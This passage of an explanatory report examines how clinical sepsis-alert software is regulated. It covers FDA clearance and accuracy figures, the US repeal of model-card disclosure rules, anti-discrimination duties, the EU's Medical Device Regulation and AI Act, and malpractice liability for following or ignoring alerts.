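Before the study, the company set a target: the lower end of the confidence interval had to exceed 80% for both of the first two measures. The device missed the target for septic stays, where even the point estimate was below 80%. The FDA still cleared it based on the totality of its results, including the accuracy of individual flags. The comparison with ImmunoScore, which assesses only patients with suspected sepsis, also accounted for the lower rate of sepsis among Bayesian Health's patients, about 3%.

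A clinician will see between seven and eight false flags for each correct one. Counted by stay, between 19% and 23% of the flagged patients had sepsis, depending on how many of the other 48 septic stays the device flagged outside the 24-hour window. Both figures are within the range that Wong and colleagues found for ESM v2. The two studies defined sepsis and timely alerts differently, so they don't show which product is better. FDA clearance means that anyone can read the test results, including the missed target, but it doesn't mean that most alerts are right. The summary contains no evidence on whether patients live longer, so the TREWS mortality study neither supports nor weakens these accuracy figures.

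### Why record vendors' scores run without clearance

Epic's first sepsis model was in use in Colorado by June 2017, before the FDA published its first draft guidance on clinical decision support (CDS) software. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, a law firm's analysis, notes that some software that seemed exempt under the second draft, from 2019, no longer qualified under the final 2022 version. By then hundreds of hospitals had built sepsis alerts into their routines. When the FDA authorised ImmunoScore, MedTech Dive reported that hospitals were already using early detection tools that the agency had not reviewed.

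Vendors could also argue that they were predicting sepsis, not diagnosing it. Silcox, an expert interviewed by MedTech Dive, said people had been unsure whether a prediction counted as a device, and that the 2022 guidance settled the point. But the guidance is a non-binding statement of how the FDA interprets the law, and the agency still has to decide whether to act against a product that hospitals already depend on.

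Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who advises companies on FDA rules, thinks the agency went too far. According to BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*, he objected that Congress never mentioned time-critical decisions, and that the test restricts both developers and the doctors who want their products. The 2026 revision partly addresses his objection, because the act requires that a clinician be able to review the basis of a recommendation, which takes time. This answer works better for a patient in shock than for one who looks well, because a doctor who has three hours to investigate can check the evidence before deciding on antibiotics.

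The case for requiring clearance rests largely on ESM v1, which hospitals used for years before outside tests showed that its accuracy was poor. An FDA review would have required those tests first, with results by patient group. But the review might also have delayed improvements, and Bayesian Health's result suggests that some products with many false alarms would have reached the market anyway.

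The FDA clears a particular product, but each hospital that tunes ESM v2 on local data ends up with different decision trees. The agency can approve a plan for future changes in advance, which might cover this tuning. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record shows that Bayesian Health's clearance includes no such plan. The FDA mainly regulates companies that sell devices, so its rules may not cover hospitals that write software for their own patients.

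### The disclosure rule and its repeal

For scores the FDA has not cleared, the main federal disclosure requirement came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies record software. Hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. In January 2024, ONC published a rule known as HTI-1, which set new requirements for decision support (ONC, 2024). Certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, so the rule reached far more hospitals than any single FDA clearance.

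From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about it, often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule's repeal, lists the main ones:

- who developed the tool and who paid for it
- its purpose, its intended patients and its known risks
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performed
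- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. A nurse could not have learned from any of this why a particular patient had a score of 30. The model card was more useful to the committee choosing a sepsis model or setting its threshold, because they could use it to check whether the developer had tested the model on patients similar to the hospital's.

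In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* says one revision would "fully remove" the model card requirements. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* says the agency's reasons were that nobody had shown the cards were clinically useful and that the White House wanted less regulation of AI.

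ONC finalised the rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reported that ONC had scaled back the proposal considerably. The final rule removed only 14 criteria, but it kept the proposed cuts to AI requirements. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, confirms that the model cards are going, and Nonalgorithmic reports that the risk management duty is going too. The $1.55 billion in Pennic's title is the estimated saving from the whole rule. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets the effective date at 27 December 2026, 60 days after publication on 28 October. A few amendments start on 1 January 2027.

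The objection about usefulness has some force, since the requirement had existed for less than a year when ONC proposed to drop it, leaving little time to study its effects. But the lack of evidence is also a reason to doubt that the cards had failed. Lu and colleagues found that, before the rule, one vendor's documents typically left out more than half of the items listed in reporting guidelines. Vendors can keep publishing the cards voluntarily, and hospitals can demand the same facts in their contracts, though this will be easier for a large hospital group than for a small rural hospital with no data scientists.

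### The rule against discrimination

Hospitals have their own duty under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services extended the section's regulations to "patient care decision support tools". These include paper tools, so the regulations cover a NEWS chart as well as ESM v2.

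Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The rule doesn't ban these inputs. ESM v2, for example, uses age. It missed most sepsis in young patients at Tufts, and a hospital with the same problem might lower the threshold for those patients.

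The duty to look for risky tools depends on whether they use inputs such as race, so it can miss other sources of bias. NEWS doesn't use race, but it does use oxygen readings, which can be too high in patients with dark skin. The general ban on discrimination still applies, though someone would first have to notice the problem. The department judges whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable partly by the hospital's size and what the developer told it about the tool. The end of the model cards may therefore leave hospitals with less information to carry out this duty.

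### European law

The European Union has no exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is at least a class IIa device, and the class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause. A company that sells a sepsis alert therefore needs an independent body to assess it. Hospitals may build and use their own devices under lighter rules if no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs.

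The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI that needs an independent assessment as a medical device, which it classes as high-risk. The provider must make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to explain its output. A provider could probably comply without showing reasons for each score, as long as clinicians can interpret the score and know its limits.

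The act also requires human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Hospitals have to give this role to people with the necessary training and authority. If a nurse at a European hospital had to follow every sepsis alert, as the cancer nurse in California believed she did, the hospital would have to make sure that someone else could overrule the alert in time.

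The act also gives patients a right to an explanation, but only for a list of high-risk uses that includes emergency patient triage and omits most other medical devices. A patient made to wait because of a triage score could ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, but could not demand the formula. The right would probably not cover a ward patient with a low deterioration score.

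Most of these duties do not apply yet. The act originally set start dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk classification, so patients probably can't use it before the new dates. The European Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the act where most high-risk duties would not apply to them directly.

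### Liability for following or ignoring an alert

US courts have decided few malpractice cases about predictive software, so lawyers mostly reason from the ordinary rules of negligence. A patient has to show that the clinician gave worse care than a reasonable colleague would have, and that this caused the harm. An alert doesn't change either requirement. A doctor who gives a litre of fluid to a patient with failing kidneys can't defend the decision just by pointing to the alert, especially if the software's label warns against relying on it alone. If a doctor examines a flagged patient, finds no sign of sepsis and records the reasoning, the doctor has a good defence even if sepsis develops later.

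Jurors may be less forgiving than this suggests. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice gained no similar advantage.

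A later experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), found that mock jurors were more likely to blame a radiologist for missing an abnormality on a scan if an AI had spotted it. Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong reduced this effect. In a sepsis case, a defence lawyer could tell the jury that about seven of every eight alerts are false. This defence is easier if the hospital has measured its own false-alert rate.

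Hospitals can be liable too, for instance if they switch on an alert without enough staff to respond. Suing the vendor is harder, because American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and a vendor can argue that it warned the doctor, who made the final decision. Contracts may also shift the cost of claims to the hospital. But clearance through the substantial equivalence route doesn't generally protect a vendor from lawsuits under state law.

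The European Union is making such claims easier. Its new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the patient only has to show that a defect is likely, and the court must then presume there is one. The company can try to rebut the presumption, but this may be hard if its own engineers can't explain the score.
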